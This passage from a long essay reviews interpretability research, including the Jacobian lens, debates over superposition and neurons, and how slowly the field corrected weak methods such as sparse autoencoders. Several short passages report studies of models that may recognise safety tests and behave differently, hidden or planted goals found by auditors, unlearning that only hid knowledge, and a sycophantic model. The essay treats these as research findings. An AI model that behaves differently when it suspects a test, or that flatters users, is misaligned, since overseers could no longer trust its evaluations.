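They also removed words such as "fake" and "fictional" from the activations during safety tests, which sometimes brought out harmful behaviour the model had not otherwise shown. As with Sonnet 4.5, the model may have stopped recognising the test. But removing "fake" also makes the model less likely to write the word, and a model that never writes down its suspicion may act on it less often. To separate these explanations, researchers need cases where the model wouldn't have written the word anyway.

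In one experiment, the researchers trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour also improved when it was not interrupted. Words such as "honest" then appeared in the lens, and removing the directions for those words undid most of the improvement. This supports the claim that the directions affect what the model does as well as what it can report.

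The basic lens can identify only concepts that fit into one token, the word or word fragment a model processes at a time. Its lists are mostly noise in about the first third of the layers. As in dictionary learning, there are more directions than dimensions, so researchers have to decide how many words a description may use.

By October, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) included an improved version, the J++ lens. Some positions in a text contribute very noisy derivatives, so this version groups similar activations, fits a separate Jacobian to each group and largely discards the groups that give poor results. In the developers' tests, it found the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably. Anthropic asked readers to treat the result like preliminary work described at a lab meeting.

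### Second thoughts about superposition

While these methods were spreading, Nick Cammarata questioned the main reason for needing a dictionary. He had helped write *Zoom In*, the 2020 essay in which a car signal appeared to spread across neurons that detect dogs. In his October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that he and Olah misread that circuit. He finds no later neuron that recovers the car signal from the dog neurons, and he knows of no other published example of such a circuit.

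Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1, the network in that essay, with design changes that had since become common, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer had been easy to interpret, but he reports that 99 to 100 percent were in the new version. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. He reports that the small ones used broader categories, such as one neuron for all cars where a larger network had several for different kinds. If networks mix unrelated concepts because they run out of neurons, the small ones should instead have been the hardest to interpret.

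He attributes most of the remaining apparent confusion to neurons that gradually start responding to related things. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it combined unrelated patterns.

His estimates for language models are far more optimistic than those from 2023, but the measures differ:

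| Work | Model | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues, 2023 | One-layer transformer | Median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability |
| OpenAI researchers, 2023 | A GPT-2 model | Short descriptions worked well for about 1.7% of neurons |
| Cammarata, 2026 | Qwen3-32B | About 90% have one main job |

The last row treats a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Cammarata classes about another 7 percent as doing two related jobs, and says he doesn't yet understand 2 to 4 percent. These numbers depend on which activations he ignores as too weak and on what he counts as one job. The models and tools have also changed since 2023, so the table can't show how much of the improvement comes from any one cause.

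Cammarata rightly calls the essay a working hypothesis. His retrained network shows that an image classifier can be much easier to interpret than InceptionV1 was, but it doesn't show the same for every large model. Elhage and colleagues' toy experiments still stand, because they showed that superposition can happen, and his hypothesis is compatible with that. His claim is also about neurons, while many sparse autoencoders work on the running list of numbers that transformer layers pass to one another. Even perfectly clear neurons wouldn't automatically explain that list.

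Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company with a commercial interest in the subject. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI had discussed buying or partnering with Goodfire, and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. In November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) gave more detailed evidence that neurons are active on few inputs and that short descriptions can predict when they are active. It included an important control, a comparison with random directions. But all five authors, including Cammarata, work at Goodfire, so this isn't an independent replication.

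### What a neuron adds

Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, one of them in its fellowship programme, provided a more independent test in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They looked at what neurons contribute to a model's output, not only at what activates them. When a neuron in a transformer has activation a, it adds a × w to the model's running list of numbers, where w is a fixed set of weights. The strength and sign of this contribution can change, but it always lies along the same line.

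One neuron in Llama 3.1 responds to questions about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and about the author of the Gospel of John. In both cases, the neuron makes the model more likely to say "John", but an automatic description based on what activated it never mentioned the name.

Shone and Dunlap found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the sampled cases. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the meaning stayed roughly the same across most layers. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

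This is consistent with the older finding that unrelated inputs can activate the same neuron, but it suggests that the older studies looked at the less informative side of a neuron, its inputs rather than its outputs. Arad and colleagues had similarly found that many autoencoder features respond to one thing and affect another. Shone and Dunlap read the outputs with the Jacobian lens, however. If a neuron adds one concept with a short name and another that no single token can express, the lens could miss the second.

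*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* tested neurons on safety tasks. It chose neurons by examining what activates each one and what it adds to the model's computation, without using labelled examples. These neurons detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches did, but usually less well than trained classifiers. They steered models about as well as trained methods did, and helped an auditor find hidden behaviour. Results from the neurons also suggested that most of the tested methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge had hidden it instead of removing it.

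A model's neurons need no extra training, so they are an obvious baseline for a sparse autoencoder. An autoencoder that takes a lot of computing power to train should do something the neurons can't.

### Sparse autoencoders after the change

Neither laboratory stopped using sparse autoencoders. Google DeepMind followed its first free collection of them with Gemma Scope 2. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their NLA's descriptions against autoencoder features and found that the two strongly agreed, though the descriptions were often more specific. They also used attribution graphs, which trace how features contribute to an answer, to check the NLA's explanation of why Opus 4.6 had ignored a rigged calculator. The graphs supported the explanation that the model had worked out the answer itself and relied on that. Autoencoders had become a way to check a newer method, though such a check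 can miss mistakes that both methods share.

Research on new versions of autoencoders also continued. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for June 2026 included preliminary work by its fellows on turn-averaged autoencoders. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) tries to improve feature descriptions, which were part of the reason autoencoders did poorly in AxBench. It trains a language model to describe a feature from its direction, without using any text that activates the feature. This method could describe a large dictionary quickly, but the descriptions need their own tests, since a fluent description can be as misleading as a plausible label.

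### Objections to the pragmatic strategy

The most serious objection is that measurable tasks may crowd out discoveries whose use nobody can predict. One reader replied to Nanda and colleagues that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, and certainly not if they had considered only plans likely to produce results within ten years. The reader also worried that safety researchers were settling for modest reductions in risk and had stopped trying to solve the central problem. Another participant answered that most progress comes from modest improvements, and that many people reasonably expect these to reduce the danger.

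Nanda and colleagues accept part of the objection. They think some people should do open-ended research, though they disagree among themselves about how much the field needs. But they want more new researchers to choose practical problems, because they expect curiosity-driven work to attract too many people, since researchers enjoy it.

Anthropic's recent work gives the critics some support. Nanda and colleagues report that Lindsey's team follows its curiosity until it finds an explanation, and uses measurable tasks mainly to check the result. Lindsey is wary of relying on such tasks earlier. The Jacobian lens came from a broad question about whether language models have something like a global workspace, yet it was soon used in safety tests. But Nanda and colleagues had already made an exception for the team because of its unusual record, and the team's success doesn't show that open-ended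 projects usually succeed.

Proxy tasks can also become targets, as reconstruction error did. A laboratory could improve its score at finding planted goals without getting better at finding goals that arise by accident. Nanda and colleagues know this and recommend regularly asking how a task could differ from the real aim. This advice depends on researchers being willing to drop a task they have built tools and a reputation around.

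New defaults already seem to be forming. Anthropic released code and trained NLAs for popular open models, and people can try NLAs and Jacobian lenses on Neuronpedia, the site that helped popularise autoencoder features. Four months after the Jacobian lens appeared, Shone and Dunlap were using it to decide what neurons mean. Reusing the lens saves work, but any systematic error in it will carry over into the studies that rely on it.

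NLAs also return to the old target, since their training rewards accurate reconstruction and their developers report the variance explained. But the first NLA paper included comparisons with simpler methods, a practice that took more than a year to become common for sparse autoencoders. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried using a trained verbalizer as the starting point for a model that answers specific questions about activations. Starting instead from a model trained to reproduce the words that came before an activation was simpler and often worked as well with fewer resources. They concluded that starting from a verbalizer was not currently the most practical choice for that job.

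## How long corrections took and what the delays cost

For each of the four methods, some researchers changed their practice within two years of strong evidence appearing against it. That figure doesn't cover people who use the methods without studying them, or include the time that passed before anyone ran a serious test. The harm from the delays is harder to establish than the dates, because nobody knows what the same researchers would have achieved with other tools.

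### Dates for the four methods

In the table below, each delay runs from the first strong contrary result to the first documented change in practice. A simpler alternative already existed in every case, so researchers did not have to wait for one. Each date is a judgement, so the last column gives the delay using another reasonable choice of dates.

| Method | Wide adoption | First strong contrary result | First shared control or benchmark | First documented change | Delay | With another choice |
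|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps | 2017 | 2018 | 2018 | 2019 | 1 year | At least 8 years |
| Linear probes | 2018 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2 years | 4 years |
| Activation patching | 2022 | 2023 | 2025 | 2025 | 2 years | 3 years |
| Dictionary learning | 2024 | January 2025 | January 2025 | March 2025 | 2 months | 9 months |

By 2017 researchers could choose among Grad-CAM, integrated gradients, LIME and SHAP. The randomisation and retraining tests appeared in 2018, and a year later designers were already running the retraining test on new methods. But the 2026 survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues found that some ordinary users still don't check whether their explanations are faithful, so the correction is still incomplete eight years after the tests appeared.

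Probes came into wide use in 2018, when free collections of tasks made results easy to compare. That year, Zhang and Bowman reported that probes scored high even on untrained networks. Hewitt and Liang introduced random labels as a control in 2019, and by 2020 Geiger and colleagues were using that control in a study mainly about patching. Alain and Bengio had already found in 2016 that probes did well on random layers. Counting from then makes the delay four years instead of two, but their network classified handwritten digits, and few people were using probes to draw conclusions about language at the time.

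Patching became popular in 2022. In 2023, Hase and colleagues found that tracing did not predict where edits would succeed, and in 2025 the MIB benchmark made the recommended settings part of a shared test. That is a delay of two years, or three if counted from Wang and colleagues' discovery of backup heads in 2022. By then, though, the most careful researchers were already using several of the recommended settings.

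The laboratories' large dictionaries all date from 2024. AxBench and the first scored test on random transformers followed in January 2025, and Google DeepMind's team cut back its research in March. An earlier start is defensible here too, because Gao and colleagues had already shown in June 2024 how much of GPT-4's ability their dictionary lost. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a series of short posts on LessWrong, complained that all the autoencoders he knew of did similarly badly and that most papers hid this by reporting the increase in loss on a linear scale. On that scale, a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 looks the same as one from 4.5 to 5.0, although the first is far more damaging. Neel Nanda largely agreed, replying that researchers didn't know how to evaluate an autoencoder's quality.

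The two-month figure for dictionary learning leaves out the wait for strong comparisons. DeepMind's team acted on them almost at once, but they appeared more than a year after the 2023 papers that made autoencoders popular. The equivalent wait was about five years for saliency maps and about three for both probes and patching, counting from the first papers to use each method. Researchers are therefore testing new methods sooner than they used to, but they also commit far more computing power to a method before those tests are done.

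### What sped correction up and what slowed it down

Software, endorsement by laboratories and benchmarks all help a method spread. Their effect on correction varied.

| Method | Free software | Laboratories | Tests and benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps | Brought in many users who did not run tests | Google employees published the main criticisms early | Changed how designers worked more than how users did |
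| Linear probes | Made it easy to refit a probe as a control | Played a small part | Popular tasks came with results for untrained networks |
| Activation patching | Offered many settings and encouraged work on GPT-2 small | Played a small part | Did not compare search methods on common terms until 2025 |
| Dictionary learning | Gave critics ready-made features to test | Sped up both adoption and the change of course | Rewarded reconstruction at first, then exposed its limits |

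Probes were the easiest method to correct, because the popular tasks and software made controls simple to copy. The randomisation test for saliency maps was a separate experiment, so a doctor or an engineer who already had a convincing picture could easily skip it.

*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) points out that methods for studying a model's internals require a deep understanding of the model and familiarity with specialised libraries such as TransformerLens and nnsight. People outside the field therefore rarely use them, especially if something simpler is available. As a result, people who had already invested in the methods probably did most of the checking.

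The laboratories' influence on dictionary learning is the hardest to judge. Gemma Scope made autoencoders more popular, but it also helped their critics. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in its dictionaries, and AxBench took its concepts from descriptions of Gemma Scope's features. When DeepMind's team later reported disappointing results, the team's reputation gave the criticism more weight. Lee Sharkey, who had co-written an early report on sparse autoencoders, called the announcement "the straw that broke the camel's back", according to the essay *Why AI research needs the philosophy of science*. Laboratory interest may now be making research on neurons more popular in a similar way. OpenAI's chief executive was drawn to Cammarata's work, as The Information reported, within weeks of its publication and before much independent testing.

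Benchmarks helped only when they measured something people wanted from the method. Orgad and colleagues argue that a new technique in mainstream machine learning has to beat established scores on realistic tasks, while an interpretability paper can succeed by being novel. They also criticise comparing interpretability methods only with one another, which they call "grading on a curve". The early contest between autoencoder designs is an example.

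### Random networks and the dead salmon

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. Standard analyses found places in its brain that seemed to respond, because they did not correct for the large number of places tested. If each place has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, testing 1,000 of them will produce about 50 false alarms.

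*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that interpretability has a broader version of the same problem. Saliency maps, probes, sparse autoencoders and causal methods have all produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The paper's remedy is to repeat an analysis on several randomised copies of the network and calculate

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well as the trained network) / (1 + number of copies)

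If none of 20 copies matches the trained network, p is 1/21, or about 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. If two do, p is 3/21, or about 0.14, and the result could easily be chance.

The researchers tried this on probes that read the sentiment of film reviews from BERT. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies of BERT. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did. Layers that fail this comparison can still contain the information, because much of it is already in the numbers that represent each word and survives random processing. A probe can therefore beat guessing by using information that was already in the network's input.

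Language researchers knew this by 2018, when Zhang and Bowman tested untrained networks, as did Conneau and colleagues. *No Training Required* (2019) studied random sentence encoders in their own right. Widening one from 300 numbers to 4,096, without any training, raised its accuracy at sorting questions by type from about 70 to 85 percent. Adebayo and colleagues also randomised image classifiers in 2018.

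Researchers took much longer to apply the same control to the newer methods. Bricken and colleagues trained a dictionary on a shuffled network in 2023 but judged it by eye. Scores came only in 2025, from Heap and colleagues. In 2026, Korznikov and colleagues compared trained dictionaries with ones that had some parts frozen at random values. Even when a probe could combine five features, the partly random dictionaries came within 3 to 8 percent of the trained ones. For causal methods, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites a 2024 paper by Shi and colleagues that applied hypothesis tests to circuits, and two papers from 2025 that found explanations in random networks.

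The division between research communities explains some of this seven-year gap, since many people who took up dictionary learning had not worked on probes. It can't explain all of it, because Bricken and colleagues thought of the control and had an automated way to score features, so they could have scored the shuffled network's features too. The delay is easier to excuse for causal methods, because a random network can't complete the sentence about John and Mary, so patching has no behaviour to explain. The risk becomes obvious only when researchers search so flexibly that they can fit an explanation to almost any network.

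Limited computing power is a weak excuse for the delays. Researchers can apply a probe or a circuit search to a finished model without retraining it, and several controls, such as shuffling the labels or rotating the activations at random, need at most one extra pass through the network. Checking a sparse autoencoder takes more computation if researchers train another one on a random network, but they can also compare it with a dictionary of random directions, which needs no training.

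Practice has started to change:

- *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) responds directly to Heap and colleagues. It compares labelled groups of features with random groups that have the same size and come from the same layers, so that only the concept differs.
- *Playing the network backward* (2026) randomises image classifiers to test a new saliency method. It also compares pairs of random networks, whose scores differ by 0.94 to 0.97 instead of the maximum of 1, so that readers know what a complete change looks like.
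- *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) looks for traces that fine-tuning leaves in a model's activations. When the researchers replaced their trained dictionary with random directions, the signal was just as strong, 16.4 standard deviations from ordinary variation compared with 15.9. They concluded that their result was not evidence about trained features, and that others could run the test without a trained dictionary. They tried only one random dictionary.

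The last case shows the control's purpose well, because the control changed the paper's own claim. But three papers are too few to show how common such controls have become.

Comparing against a random network also doesn't reveal every mistake. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the example of a network that copies its input, 0 or 1, to two components, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. If a researcher sets B to 0, the output stays correct, so A looks like the whole circuit. Setting A to 0 makes B look like the whole circuit in the same way. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help, because each has one component. The researcher needs a different test, such as setting A to 1 when the input is 0. The network then outputs 1, while a circuit made of B alone predicts 0. Only the circuit with both components predicts the results of all such tests.

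### Time, computing and late comparisons

Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind give the clearest account of lost time. They judge that progress in their 2024 work on sparse autoencoders was "much slower than it could have been" if they had measured it by practical tasks. They began hoping that autoencoders would make any activation interpretable, but six months after Bricken and colleagues' paper, they had learned little about whether that was possible.

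This judgement supports the strategy the team was recommending, and nobody can rerun 2024 to check it. It is still plausible, because linear probes and prompts were available throughout, so the team could have tested much earlier whether autoencoder features outperformed them.

The computing costs are easier to document, but less clearly wasted. Training Gemma Scope took a great deal of computing power. Some of its users learned little from the features, but its critics needed the same dictionaries to show what was wrong. Anyone totaling the waste in dollars would have to separate these uses and put a value on the discoveries people made along the way.

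Other researchers had warned about weak evaluation before most of this work began. Orgad and colleagues cite a 2023 argument by the safety researcher Stephen Casper that poor evaluation was holding back practical tools. Dan Hendrycks, another safety researcher, has said he left interpretability out of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a 2021 research agenda, because he was sceptical of it. After DeepMind's team changed direction, he called the outcome "entirely foreseeable" and blamed the community's reverence for its leading figures.

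Casper's warning was the more useful of the two because a researcher who took it seriously in 2023 could have added a baseline to the next experiment. General doubt about a field doesn't identify which of its methods will fail. The delay for dictionary learning would be about two years instead of two months if it were counted from Casper's warning. But a warning is not a contrary result, and researchers could reasonably have answered that they were still building the tools.

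Publishing habits probably delayed the comparisons. Orgad and colleagues write that reviewers accept novel methods without a demonstrated use and may dismiss practical demonstrations as "merely engineering". Of the papers submitted to a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8 percent were flagged by at least one reviewer as not actionable enough. The share may be higher elsewhere, since everyone who submitted knew that practical use was the theme, but the figure may also overstate the problem, since one reviewer's objection was enough to count a paper.

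### Parameter decomposition and neurons

Researchers who work on one method have less time for others. Sharkey thinks parameter decomposition may be a better approach. It splits a network's fixed weights, rather than its activations, into components. The components have to add up to the original weights, and each should carry out one mechanism. Removing a component should not change the network's output on inputs that don't depend on it.

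For example, parameter decomposition splits a layer that doubles its first input and triples its second into a doubling component and a tripling one. Removing the tripling component leaves the output for (1, 0) at (2, 0), but changes the output for (1, 1) from (2, 3) to (2, 0). Sparse autoencoders have no comparable rule to stop them from splitting a feature for dogs into one for each breed, and then splitting the breeds. But in June 2025, Sharkey acknowledged that parameter decomposition could not yet handle models large enough to prove its worth.

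The method has since contributed to the argument about superposition. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) gives four reasons for her doubts. One is that VPD, a version of the method, found fewer active components in a model's MLP layers than there were neurons. If the network had packed extra mechanisms into those layers, one might expect more components than neurons, though VPD could have missed some. She still expects something like superposition in the residual stream, which carries information between layers and is where many sparse autoencoders operate.

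Parameter decomposition doesn't meet the test for lock-in during 2023 and 2024, because the method wasn't ready for anyone to switch to. The popularity of autoencoders may have delayed its development, and any such delay did real harm that can't be measured. Cowan's model of adoption describes a similar problem, in which a neglected technology remains risky to choose because so few people have tried it.

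Neurons are a stronger case, since they were available from the start and required no training. Tigges and colleagues write that much of the field turned to learned features because it believed neurons were too complicated to study. Shone and Dunlap trace the move to three observations: neurons respond to unrelated inputs, representations seem to change between layers, and facts seem to involve many neurons. They now think all three problems were less serious than they looked.

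Even so, researchers tested neurons before abandoning them. Both of the 2023 papers on autoencoders compared features with neurons, and the features did better. Those comparisons relied mostly on the texts that activated each neuron, while Shone and Dunlap got their clearest results from what neurons add to the output, using a tool from 2026. In their safety tests, neurons usually didn't beat trained classifiers. Researchers probably lost a baseline that needed no extra training and could have shown sooner which tasks needed an autoencoder, but perhaps not much more.

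### Claims about safety and policy

Slow correction does the most harm when people rely on a method to declare a system safe. In April 2025, a month after DeepMind's team published its disappointing results, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, was far more hopeful about the field in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He said he would bet strongly on a reliable "MRI for AI" within five to ten years, and that Anthropic aimed to be able to detect most model problems by 2027.

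He used this prospect to argue for export controls on chips. If the controls gave democracies a lead of one or two years, he wrote, they could use some of that time to let interpretability mature before building the most powerful systems. But he also supported the controls for other reasons, and he advised governments not to mandate interpretability tests yet, because it wasn't clear what a law should require. There is no sign that a government adopted a policy because of an overrated interpretability method.

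The forecast may still come true. Lindsey explains that Anthropic's team has since stopped making a complete account of a network its main goal, but the monitors it now wants to build could help meet the 2027 target. Amodei had less support for presenting superposition as the established reason neurons look incoherent. He did not mention that the evidence came largely from toy models and a few examples.

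Potts (2025) was more cautious in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. He had worked with Geiger on an early form of patching and calls interpretability one of his favourite research areas. But four months after Amodei's essay, he wrote that he still had no success story in AI safety to point to. His example was a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users excessively. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the standing instructions, without needing to find a circuit as far as the public knows.

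By December 2025, Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 provided a better example. Ordinary steering exposed a misleading test score, and sparse autoencoders did no better. The case supports interpretability as a field, but it also supports the complaint that researchers had put too much effort into sparse autoencoders.

Claims that a danger is absent deserve the most suspicion. Orgad and colleagues consider it largely an open question whether interpretability can support such claims, even for models with public weights. A regulator who treated an autoencoder's features as a complete list of a model's concepts could overlook rare ones, because the method can miss them with little change in its usual scores.

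### The case for shared methods

Common tools also produced benefits. In *From Insights to Actions* (2024), Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues tried to measure how interpretability and related analysis had influenced language research. They collected papers from two leading conferences between 2018 and 2023, along with every paper those cited or were cited by, 185,384 in all. They also surveyed 138 people, 61 percent of whom didn't work on interpretability.

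Most respondents thought progress over the previous five years would have been slower without interpretability research, but not impossible. People who worked in the field rated its effect lower than outsiders did. They may know its weaknesses better, or outsiders may see only its best papers. Probing was a theme in 24 percent of the papers respondents named as influences, so a method with well-known flaws had still been useful to many people.

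The citation evidence is also mixed. Among papers from other areas that drew heavily on popular interpretability work, more than 33 percent proposed new methods. But 28 of the 50 most-cited papers outside interpretability were not highly influenced by any interpretability work. These figures depend on software to classify each paper's subject and estimate which citations mattered most. Mosbach and colleagues also left out the BlackboxNLP workshop, LessWrong and Anthropic's reports, and their sample of conference papers ends in 2023, so their data provide almost no evidence about dictionary learning.

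Orgad and colleagues credit the discovery of induction heads with influencing the design of Mamba, an alternative to the transformer. Potts cites other models that benefited from the same discovery. The community that later concentrated on dictionary learning made this discovery through its habit of building on one another's results.

Some of the negative results required mature tools, as defenders of the field can also argue. Wu and colleagues could not have tested 500 features in a chat model until someone had trained the dictionaries and described their contents. An unfavourable result from a crude autoencoder in 2023 might have shown only that the autoencoder was crude. But the argument doesn't apply to random-network controls, which work on small models, or to testing a linear probe on the same data. Researchers could have done both with the tools they had.

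Potts also warns against dismissing unfashionable research, since many people once mocked neural networks as a dead end. His examples are all areas that recovered, and a list of ideas that were rightly dismissed would be longer and less memorable. His point works better as an argument against abandoning a whole field than as a defence of any one method. Most critics of sparse autoencoders were asking for a baseline in the same experiment, not for researchers to abandon the field. Adding one would have left the dictionaries, software and earlier results available to everyone.

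We don't know what would have happened if those baselines had arrived in 2023. Researchers might have moved to neurons or parameter decomposition sooner, or they might have dropped autoencoders before anyone used them to help find a hidden goal. The closest comparison is with language researchers, who had controls for probes within a few years of adopting probes. But they had labelled data and a clear task, while people training autoencoders were looking for concepts that nobody had labelled. The autoencoder baselines therefore took longer partly because the problem was harder, though we can't tell from the dates how much of the difference this explains.
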